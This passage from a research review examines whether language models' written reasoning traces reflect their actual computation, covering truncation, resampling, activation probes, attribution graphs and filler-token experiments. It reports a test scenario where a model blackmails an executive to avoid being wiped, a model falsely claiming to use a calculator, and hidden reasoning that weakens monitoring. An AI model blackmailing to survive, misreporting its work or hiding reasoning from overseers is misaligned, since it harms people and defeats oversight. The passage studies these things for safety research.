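| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from ordered text about the question at hand. Length and the general style of reasoning contribute little.

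Forcing an answer can also create effects unrelated to reasoning. Qwen3-8B became less accurate when it received the last tenth of its own trace. In 27% of its traces, it had written a formatting command that puts a box around the answer, and this command pushed its forced answer towards the letter A.

Ballon and colleagues next gave a model's partial trace to a different, usually stronger model. They used only questions on which the first model's answer at that point was wrong. The rescue rate is the share of these questions on which the second model answers correctly, and the anchoring rate is the share on which it repeats the first model's wrong answer. The second model either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning first. The ranges below cover the different pairs of models on GPQA Diamond.

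| Share of wrong trace given | Rescue, answering at once | Rescue, after more reasoning | Anchoring, answering at once | Anchoring, after more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21–34% | 43–68% | 28–51% | 15–33% |
| 80% | 16–25% | 26–50% | 50–66% | 30–57% |

A model that has to answer at once often accepts a wrong trace that it would have rejected with more time. Truncation tests rely on these immediate answers, which are therefore a poor guide to what the model would have concluded if it had continued. But the anchoring rates probably exaggerate the influence of the text, because questions that the first model still gets wrong after 80% of its trace tend to be hard, and the second model might have made some of the same mistakes without the trace.

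### Scoring single steps

A trace can matter as a whole even if many of its sentences do nothing. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure each step's contribution with what they call the True-Thinking Score (TTS). They alter a step s by slightly changing its numbers, then stop the trace right after it and prompt for the final result. Let y* be the model's answer after the complete trace. The score combines two differences in the probability of y*:

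N = P(y* | earlier steps intact, s intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, s altered)

S = P(y* | earlier steps altered, s intact) − P(y* | earlier steps altered, s altered)

TTS(s) = ½(|N| + |S|).

N measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier steps are intact. S measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are unreliable. Because of the absolute values, a step that pushes the model away from y* also counts as having an effect.

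Suppose a trace works out 7 + 5 + 9 = 21 and then checks the sum in a different order. If the earlier work is intact, altering the check might lower the probability of 21 from 0.98 to 0.97, so N = 0.01. If the earlier numbers are altered, the probability might be 0.60 with a correct check and 0.10 with an altered one, so S = 0.50. The TTS is the average of N and S, 0.255. A test that altered only the check would have found almost no effect, because the original work and the check each support the answer independently.

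Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its TTS is at most 0.005, which means that altering it changes the probability of the answer by half a percentage point or less on average. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. In Zhao and colleagues' web summary of an earlier version, 12% of the steps in which one model appeared to check its work also scored near zero, as did 21% in another model.

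Tests that removed steps give some independent support for the score. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened traces, which reduced its tokens per problem from 732 to 488 and left its accuracy unchanged at 88%. That is a reduction of one third, although the paper reports it as 66%.

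The percentages of decorative steps may be too high, because the score depends on an answer forced immediately after each step. Early in a long solution, the model may be unable to give the right answer whether the latest step is correct or not. The probability of a right answer is then close to zero in both cases, and so is the TTS, even if the rest of the solution builds on that step. Zhao and colleagues do find higher scores later in the trace on average, and they acknowledge that their method may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

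### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Resampling avoids the forced answer by letting the model finish its reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compare two sets of 100 continuations for each sentence in a trace. In one set the sentence stays in place. In the other the model continues from just before it and writes something else. They discard replacements that mean nearly the same as the original, and define the sentence's importance as

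D(p′ ‖ p) = Σₐ p′(a) log[p′(a) / p(a)],

where p(a) is the probability of final answer a with the original sentence and p′(a) is its probability with a different one. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical. If a correct answer has a probability of 80% with the sentence and 40% without it, and there is only one wrong answer, the importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38.

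In one of their examples, the model must find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first reasons that five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits (110). In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Continuations that include this sentence are much more likely to end in the right answer. Forcing the model to answer at that point does not reveal the change, because it has not yet done the conversion.

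The same contrast appears across the study's 20 traces. Calculations seem to matter most with forced answers, while sentences that set out a plan or express doubt about earlier work usually matter most with resampling. A calculation may be essential to the answer and still score low under resampling, because once the model has chosen a plan it will carry out that calculation anyway. The evidence comes mainly from one 14-billion-parameter model and ten problems, chosen because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time.

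Resampling also addresses the objection that edited text is unlike anything the model would write. Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters with a fictional scenario in which a model manages a company's email. The model learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to wipe it that afternoon, and it sometimes resorts to blackmail. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from different traces or different models. For comparison, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and picked one that expressed the intended meaning.

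Inserting sentences from outside changed the blackmail rate very little on average. Sentences resampled from the model in context had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. 25–28% of the outside sentences had no visible effect in the text immediately around them, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. An experimenter who used only handwritten edits could easily have concluded that the model was ignoring its trace.

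This doesn't hold for mathematics problems, where 32% of resampled sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 9% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. The error from using unnatural text therefore varies with the task, and there is no standard way to adjust for it.

A model might also behave differently because it notices that someone has tampered with its trace. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces they gave to four open reasoning models and warned the models of possible changes. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling which traces had been altered, even when the last half of a trace was missing. Without the warning, they performed at chance. When told that one step had changed,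 they found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on MMLU-Pro questions, but almost never located a deletion or a paraphrase.

Suspicion of tampering is therefore unlikely to explain many results from editing tests on models like these. But a model can ignore a sentence that doesn't fit without recognizing it as an edit, so the findings are compatible with Macar and colleagues' results.

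### Steps that the model can replace

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret even if the model wrote every word in the trace, because the model may restore what the experimenter removed. If someone deletes "7 + 5 = 12", the model may write the same sum two lines later and still answer 21, which makes the deleted step look useless.

Macar and colleagues resample again whenever the idea reappears in the trace. They define an idea's resilience as the number of rounds it takes before the idea stops reappearing. They then compute importance as before, but only from continuations in which nothing similar appears in the rest of the trace.

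In the blackmail scenario, this method separated sentences that had seemed about equally important. Declarations such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after roughly one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed what the model did (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a considerably larger effect. The model was about as likely to blackmail without the talk of survival, which a reader would naturally take as its motive. Macar and colleagues do not conclude that self-preservation played no role, because their method tests only the text and a motive could operate in the activations.

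The same limit applies to calculations. After the experimenter removes every written "12", the model can still compute 12 internally and reach 21. But it may have used the written number in the original run, as a person who can do a sum mentally may still read an intermediate result from the page. An unchanged answer shows only that the model could do without the written step, so "decorative" is too strong a word for many steps with a low TTS.

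Zhao and colleagues changed activations to test more directly whether models use a written step. They took the average difference between the activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it at steps that contained an error the model had been ignoring. At the most effective layer, this made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 55% of cases on a set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random vector of the same size. A Llama model switched in 17.6% of cases, fewer than when the researchers increased its attention to the step. The Qwen result suggests that whether a model follows a written step depends partly on something measurable in its activations, but it doesn't show which steps the model followed before the researchers intervened.

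## Is the answer settled before the trace reaches it?

Editing a trace shows how a model responds to altered text, but not what it had already worked out when it wrote the original. To find out, researchers look for the final answer in the model's activations while it is still writing. If they can read the answer there long before the text favours it, much of the later reasoning may only restate or justify an answer the model already had.

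### Predicting the answer at each point of a trace

To train an answer probe, researchers let a model reason through many multiple-choice questions and save its activations at every token. They label each trace with the option the model eventually chose, then adjust the probe to predict this label from the activations, leaving the model unchanged. On new questions, they apply the probe at successive points in the trace and plot its estimate of how likely the model is to choose each option.

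Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared this curve with two others. For the first, they cut the trace off at the same point and forced the model to answer. For the second, they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judge which option the original model was leaning toward. They instructed Gemini not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

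One question in the study asked what the term "New World Order" meant. From the start of the trace, the probe gave option B a probability above 90%. The model, DeepSeek's R1, still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The table uses invented figures to show roughly how the three curves might run for such a question.

| Share of the trace so far | Probe's probability for B | Forced answer's probability for B | Text-only reader |
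|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.90 | N/A |
| 25% | 0.93 | 0.88 | N/A |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.91 | N/A |
| 75% | 0.95 | 0.96 | B |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 | B |

The probe and the forced answer favour B at all five points, so each has an accuracy of 100%. The reader favours B at two, so its accuracy is 40%. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning with a gap like this "performative". Most of them work at the interpretability company Goodfire, which published a shorter web version of the paper. That version, *Reasoning Theater*, explains that the word describes a mismatch and does not accuse models of deception.

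### Easy and hard questions

The main experiments used two large open models, R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU-Redux, a version of the MMLU exam questions with faulty items removed. They tested the probes on 528 other questions from the same set and then, without retraining, on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

R1's final answer is not readable at every token of its trace. A simple probe given one token's activations at a time predicted the answer on MMLU-Redux with 32% accuracy, averaged over the whole trace, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, reached 88%.

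A more powerful probe might also work out part of the answer itself. To rule this out, the researchers trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored only 28%. But random labels contain nothing that carries over to new questions, so any probe would have scored near chance. The forced answers are better evidence because they need no probe. They too were often right from the beginning on MMLU-Redux.

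On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise the contrast by comparing how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rise. If the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over a whole trace and the reader's from 20% to 90%, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.70, and the performativity rate is the difference, 0.55. The actual calculation also smooths the curves and averages the difference in slope over short stretches of the trace.

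| Model | Rate on MMLU-Redux | Rate on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is very clear for R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS. Replacing the probe with forced answers gives the same pattern. A rate near zero only means that the two curves rise at the same speed, so the probe could still be well ahead of the reader throughout. The reader's instructions also made it cautious. This widens the gap on easy questions, where a less cautious reader could often guess the model's answer from the question alone.

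A more practical measure is how much of the trace can be skipped. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's choice as the answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, which has hard questions, they saved 33% with no loss of accuracy, so about a third of R1's text there came after the probe could supply the answer.

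### Apparent changes of mind

Traces often contain remarks such as "Wait" or "I just realized", which suggest that the model is revising its view. If the answer was settled from the start, these remarks would not reflect a real revision. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux. These traces contained 2.0 apparent changes of mind per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other traces. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

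In the paper's counts, such moments are about twice as common when the probe is less confident, so a single "Wait" is modest evidence that the model was uncertain. The counts don't support the abstract's stronger claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's reading.

The timing is even less clear. The researchers looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading option and checked whether the trace showed a change of mind within a window of ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a jump as at other times. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the changes of mind seemed to come before the jumps. The results also varied with the size of the window.

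In one trace, the text and the probe did change together. The question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first favoured B, the answer under Python 2 rules, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered each option. At step 38 the model considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to C. Stopping the trace at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer. A probe's high confidence shows which answer the model favours at that moment, but that answer may still change.

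### A step-by-step measure of timing

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. At every step, they measured whether the model had committed to the correct answer and whether the trace had reached it. To measure commitment, they used the logit lens, which needs no training and converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. They counted a model as committed at a step if the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. They counted the trace as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared in the text.

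The alignment score is the share of steps on which these two signals agree. If a model commits to an answer at step 3 of 10 but the text doesn't state it until step 8, the signals disagree at steps 3 to 7 and the score is 50%. The score averaged 61.9% across models and problem sets. Of 168,302 mismatches, 58.0% were what Li, Yang and colleagues call "confabulated steps", where the trace continues but the lens reading barely changes. They conclude that a trace can improve accuracy and still be an unreliable report of when the model formed its answer.

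They support this with two experiments on the text, both limited to traces in which only one kind of mismatch stood out. In the paired-truncation test, they cut each trace at a confabulated step, at a step one or two places away, and at a random step, forcing an answer each time. Across 2,088 traces, accuracy after the cut at the confabulated step was 2.8 percentage points higher than after the nearby cut and 7.8 points higher than after the random one. They argue that cutting at the confabulated step should not have helped if the model still needed the text after it.

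But they used the lens to choose the cut, placing it at the confabulated step where the correct answer had its highest probability. A forced answer is more likely to be right there than at a random point, whether or not the later text matters. The benefit over the nearby cut also varied by task, from about 8 points on two sets of logic puzzles to close to zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, where the model may still have been working out the answer.

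The donor-corruption test replaces one confabulated step with text of the same length from a different problem and leaves the rest of the trace in place. Across 1,733 traces, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The same replacement at a nearby or random step lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The paper infers that the model was ignoring the confabulated steps when it first wrote the trace. But corrupting any step had only a small effect, so another possible explanation is that the model can usually recover what it needs from the rest of the text.

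The lens also may not measure commitment. On ProsQA, a set of problems about following links between made-up categories, a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 seemed to commit to one answer at step 1 and then wrote more than 30 further steps. Yet models scored near zero on ProsQA when they had to answer without a trace, and above 94% when they could write one. A model that needed the trace to find the right answer is unlikely to have settled on it at step 1. The lens may instead be detecting that a word from the question is likely to come up in the text.

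The lens can also detect an answer too late. In one algebra problem, the trace derived the minimum value from a standard inequality, but the lens reading jumped from 0 to 1 only at the next step, where the text stated the result. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the lens may show when the model is ready to write the answer instead of when it knows the solution. They also report that traces improve accuracy most where alignment is lowest (a correlation of −0.42), but the correlation disappears when ProsQA is excluded.

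### Plans for the whole trace or for the next step

A model could start without an answer but with a plan for reaching one. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how far ahead a model's activations can predict its trace. Their probe, Tele-Lens, uses the activations at a single token to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. They applied it to 12 datasets and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning.

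In the Parity task, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. Each new occurrence reverses the answer, so a partial count doesn't predict the final one. For Qwen3-32B, the probe's average probability for the final answer stayed between 0.50 and 0.52 until the trace had covered the last digit, then rose to 0.94. In another task, which asks whether a chain of links connects two points, the answer became readable only after the trace had followed a complete path.

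On questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the probe often detected the answer within the first few tokens. But its accuracy at that stage was nearly always lower than the model's own accuracy when it answered without a trace. Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a vague "gist".

The probe's predictions of the text itself quickly became less accurate further ahead. In the specially trained model, the true token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often after that. The probe mostly could not predict the length of the reasoning. The exceptions were Parity and one other task, where a longer list requires a longer trace, so the probe could rely on the length of the question.

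These results mostly agree with those of Boppana and colleagues. Both studies find that answers form early on recall questions and emerge during the trace on problems that require many steps. They differ on how strong the early signal is, and probe design may explain much of the difference. Tele-Lens reads one token at a time, so it could miss information spread over several tokens. Single-token probes also did badly in *Reasoning Theater*. Missed information is unlikely to explain the Parity result, however, because models that answer Parity without a trace do no better than chance.

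Tele-Lens and the logit-lens study conflict on problems about following links. Li, Yang and colleagues find that models commit to an answer at the start of ProsQA traces, while Xu and colleagues find no commitment on a similar task until the path is complete. The Tele-Lens result is more convincing because its probe was trained to predict the final answer and the result fits what models can do without a trace.

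The evidence still does not fully support the title *No Global Plan*. A model might represent a general approach, such as converting a number to decimal first, without representing the exact words or the length of the text. Tele-Lens did not test for plans of that kind.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe can find an answer in the activations even if nothing later in the network uses it. For example, a model given a history question may represent which option sounds familiar. That option may match its final answer most of the time, even though a separate process determines what the model writes. To find out whether the model uses the information, an experimenter has to change it in the activations and see whether the answer changes.

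Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's answer can be predicted from its activations before the trace begins. They used five small models without reasoning training and four sets of yes-or-no questions. Their probe is a direction, w, which they computed by taking the average activations at the last token before the trace for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracting the average for those it answered "no". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the probe scored above 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, the task on which the trace helped most.

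They then steered the models by adding a multiple of w to the activations x at every token after the prompt:

x′ = x + αw.

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Any large change can disrupt a model, so the control was to add vectors of the same length in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w flipped more answers than the control did in every model and task. The traces often changed to fit the new answer. When steered towards "yes" on a sports question, one model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the written facts stayed correct, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

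This is good evidence that the direction can influence the answer, but it doesn't fully establish that the models had decided beforehand. The researchers kept adding w up to and including the answer, so the steering may have just pushed the models to write "yes" at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest a future test that stops the steering before the answer.

The models usually didn't need the trace to give their early answers, but a trace could still change them. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted a trace that argued for the opposite answer, between 52% and 78% of answers changed on the anachronism task, where the probe had been almost perfect.

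GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, behaved differently. The probe was much less accurate on three of the tasks. On anachronisms it still scored above 0.9, but steering had a negligible effect there too. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write, though their steering method may also be poorly suited to this model. In either case, the probe could detect the answer on anachronisms, but the researchers could not show that the model used it. *Reasoning Theater* bases its evidence for early commitment in larger reasoning models on probes and forced answers, so it also leaves open whether those models use the early answer.

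Li, Yang and colleagues tried removing information instead of adding it. They multiplied the activations' component along the answer token's direction by 1, 3, 5 or 10 and subtracted the result from the activations. In the most affected case, ProsQA with the 32-billion-parameter version of R1, 11 of 20 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On GPQA-Diamond, no more than 10% changed in any model. But multiplying by 1 already removes the component, and larger values reverse it. At 5, one trace broke down and repeated a fragment of the answer endlessly. Some of the changes therefore reflect damage to the model's ability to write the answer's token.

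Another control is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In the usual procedure, described in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), the experimenter runs the model on a normal input and on an altered one that makes it fail, then replaces one activation in the failed run with the matching one from the normal run. If the model then gives the right answer, that activation carried something needed to produce it.

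*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses patching on grade-school arithmetic problems. The researchers copied activations from single tokens of a written solution into a run where the same model had to answer directly. This sometimes led to the right answer even when the written solution was wrong, which means the activations contained information that could have helped solve the problem. Patching can thus show that a model is able to use some information, but not that it did so in the original run.

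### Translating activations into words

Probes detect only what researchers train them to detect. An attribution graph instead starts from the output and traces which internal features contributed to it. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers can link to a meaning, such as that the model is about to write a number beginning with 8. Anthropic researchers used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

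"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compares three of Claude's traces with graphs of the computation behind them. In the first, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the root of 64, as the text said. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation. In the third, the user asked for the same cosine multiplied by 5 and mentioned getting 4 by hand. The text read as a calculation that led to 4, but the graph showed Claude working backwards, taking the 4 from the prompt and dividing it by 5 to get 0.8, which it wrote as the cosine.

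The researchers checked this by suppressing the features for "4", "5" or the division, which moved Claude's answer away from 0.8. They also varied the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the trace always ended at the new suggestion, while in the square-root problem, Claude kept getting 8 for the root of 64. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it identifies the source of the answer and shows that changing the source changes the text.

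However, this evidence comes from a few selected prompts, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. The graphs also don't explain why Claude attended to the suggested answer. Because the method misses some of the computation, the researchers can't rule out that Claude did a hidden calculation while producing the trace that seemed to be a guess.

The same work found a form of planning that Tele-Lens might miss. At the line break before a new line of a poem, Claude's activations already represented several rhyming words that could end that line. This plan covers only one line of verse, far less than a whole trace, but it extends beyond the next word or two.

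Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to automate the comparison between internal states and text. Their method, VERITAS, uses a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in each layer's activations would alter the last layer at the same token and at later ones, averaged over ordinary text. The lens then converts an activation into the words that the model becomes more likely to produce because of it, possibly much later.

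Wang and colleagues used traces that existing benchmarks label as faithful or unfaithful. They divided each trace into phases and tracked how the internal words and the written words changed from one phase to the next. The two changed in more similar ways in the faithful traces, especially towards the end. To build a detector, they took questions that had both kinds of trace, found the internal words that best distinguished the faithful traces, and trained a simple classifier on how strongly and where those words appeared.

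Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing scores 0.5. On this measure, VERITAS averaged 0.749 over five datasets with a Qwen3 model and 0.737 with a Llama 3.1 model. The best competing methods reached 0.655 and 0.644, respectively. A language model that judged only the text of the Qwen3 traces averaged about 0.58.

The activations therefore contain signs of unfaithfulness that a reader of the text would miss. But the classifier scores only the internal words and doesn't directly measure how well they match the trace. It also learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of labelled traces. In the unfaithful group, for instance, words about explaining and reporting were more prominent internally, and words related to the question faded early. These patterns might accompany unfaithful reasoning without causing it, and testing that would require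 interventions like those used on Claude's cosine problem.

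## How much reasoning happens without readable text?

If a model's activations contain the answer before it appears in the trace, the model has done some of its reasoning without writing it down. Researchers measure how much a model can do this way by removing the readable reasoning and testing what the model can still solve. They either make it answer immediately or first give it text unrelated to the problem.

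### Filler tokens

Filler tokens carry no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. They do not add layers, so in theory they help only with calculations the model can do in parallel.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that filler can help with such tasks, but only in models trained with it. Lanham and colleagues' assistant, which had no such training, gained nothing from dots. Newer models can benefit without that training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 of them on synthetic problems, mainly multiplying two four-digit numbers and evaluating nested expressions such as ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder after division.

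Each prompt contained ten solved examples with filler between each question and its answer, followed by a new question, the same filler and the word "Answer:". The researchers wrote that word on the model's behalf so that it could not write out any reasoning first. In the main comparison, the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100 for every question. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 problems per task for six of the models.

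| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

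The largest gain reported in the paper's abstract is 13 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is probably inflated. Its developer does not let users write the start of an answer, so the researchers could not use that method to prevent open reasoning, and the model reasoned openly in about 90% of its responses. The researchers discarded those responses, which probably left the easier problems. The same distortion raised Opus 4.5's score with filler to 67.4%, compared with 57.0% when the researchers prevented open reasoning.

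Repeating the filler word "pause" after a multiplication question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 8.9 points, while the same filler before the question raised it by only 1.6 points. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model cannot use filler that comes before the question to work on it. The difference in accuracy suggests that Opus 4.5 uses the extra positions after the question to work on the problem.

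But a gain from filler tokens does not prove that the model did hidden reasoning about the problem. Without any solved examples, adding counting tokens as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy stayed at 60.7%, so the model could not have used those positions to work on the multiplication in this test. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or that the shift in token positions helped. They did not run the blocking test on Claude, where the gains were larger.

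The choice of filler also affects accuracy. Digits of pi and random numbers lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples and raised it when there were ten. The larger Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy fell from 90.6% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals, because the model wrote long responses instead of using the short answer format. Some of the differences between fillers therefore reflect changes in the model's behavior rather than in how much it can compute.

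Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B count how many variables a piece of code assigns, a task where animal names helped a lot as filler and Fibonacci numbers helped little. They copied the activations at the filler positions from a run with animals into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. Copying at any of the tested layers up to layer 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, while copying at layer 70 or above recovered none of it.

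The result for the first layers means little, since replacing activations there is almost the same as replacing the words. The decline after layer 30 suggests that the information later positions use from the filler mostly reaches them somewhere between layers 30 and 70. A probe trained to read the right answer from the filler positions reached 70.0% accuracy at layer 75 with animals and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. As with other probes, this shows that the information was present, but not that the model used it.

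Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler could help a model do something that the visible task does not reveal. They told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers, but to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, and its multiplication was equally accurate in both cases. With two more complicated conditions, filler made no significant difference. Checking for an odd product takes very little computation, since the product is odd only when both numbers end in an odd digit, but even with filler the model failed to reply "N/A" for more than half of the odd products.

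Ordinary reasoning text could in principle also act as filler, giving a model room for computation that the text doesn't show. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-235B on pairs of school mathematics problems, rewarding it for answering the second correctly and penalising any visible work on the second problem in the trace for the first. The model answered 96.5% of the second problems correctly, but it did equally well when a single random token replaced the first trace, so its accuracy did not depend on hidden work in that trace.

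### Time horizons without a trace

Filler experiments show that models can do some unwritten computation, but a few points of accuracy on multiplication don't convey how hard a problem they can solve this way. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) measures that difficulty in human time. A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model solves with 50% success without writing any reasoning.

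To compute it, the researchers estimate how long people take over each problem in a collection of benchmarks. The model answers without a trace, and the researchers adjust its scores for lucky guesses. They then fit a curve that relates the chance of success P to the human time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ).

Here h is the time horizon and s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 3 minutes and s is 0.5, the model solves 50% of 3-minute tasks, 67% of 45-second tasks and 33% of 12-minute tasks. To see how uncertain h is, the researchers repeat the fit thousands of times on random resamples of the data.

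The estimated horizon for GPT-5.5 was just over 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from less than a minute to about an hour. The horizon had doubled roughly once a year across successive models. If that trend continued from mid-2026, it would reach about 12 minutes in mid-2028.

GPT-6 Astra appears to have passed that point. When the same group ran it on 37 of their benchmarks, it scored at least 98% on ten, and the curve became almost flat. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the best fit gave an 80% chance of success on one-minute tasks and a 50% chance on tasks of two and a half hours. Because the curve is so flat, small changes in the data move the 50% estimate by hours. Its 95% interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks in the collection.

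The group tried to make the estimate usable by adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The group's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the median is 1.1 hours, and with twenty it is 16 minutes. Adding no imaginary benchmarks and leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gives 9 minutes, but this discards the tasks it does best. Astra would plausibly fail at a 32-hour task without a reasoning trace, but nobody has shown that it would fail every two-hour task, so the upper end of the interval is less well supported than the lower end.

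The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) arrived at a similar figure with a different method. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings of December 2, Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models AISI tested, the equivalent was at most about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of problem difficulty and cover only mathematics.

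The lowest of these estimates for Astra, 8 minutes, is more than a year ahead of the trend from GPT-5.5, and 40 minutes would be almost four years ahead. However, the interval for GPT-5.5 reaches an hour, so the size of the jump is much less certain than its direction. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's report on its testing, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

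Accuracy on individual benchmarks shows the jump without any curve-fitting. The scores below are for answers without a trace.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (inferring visual rules) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
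| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

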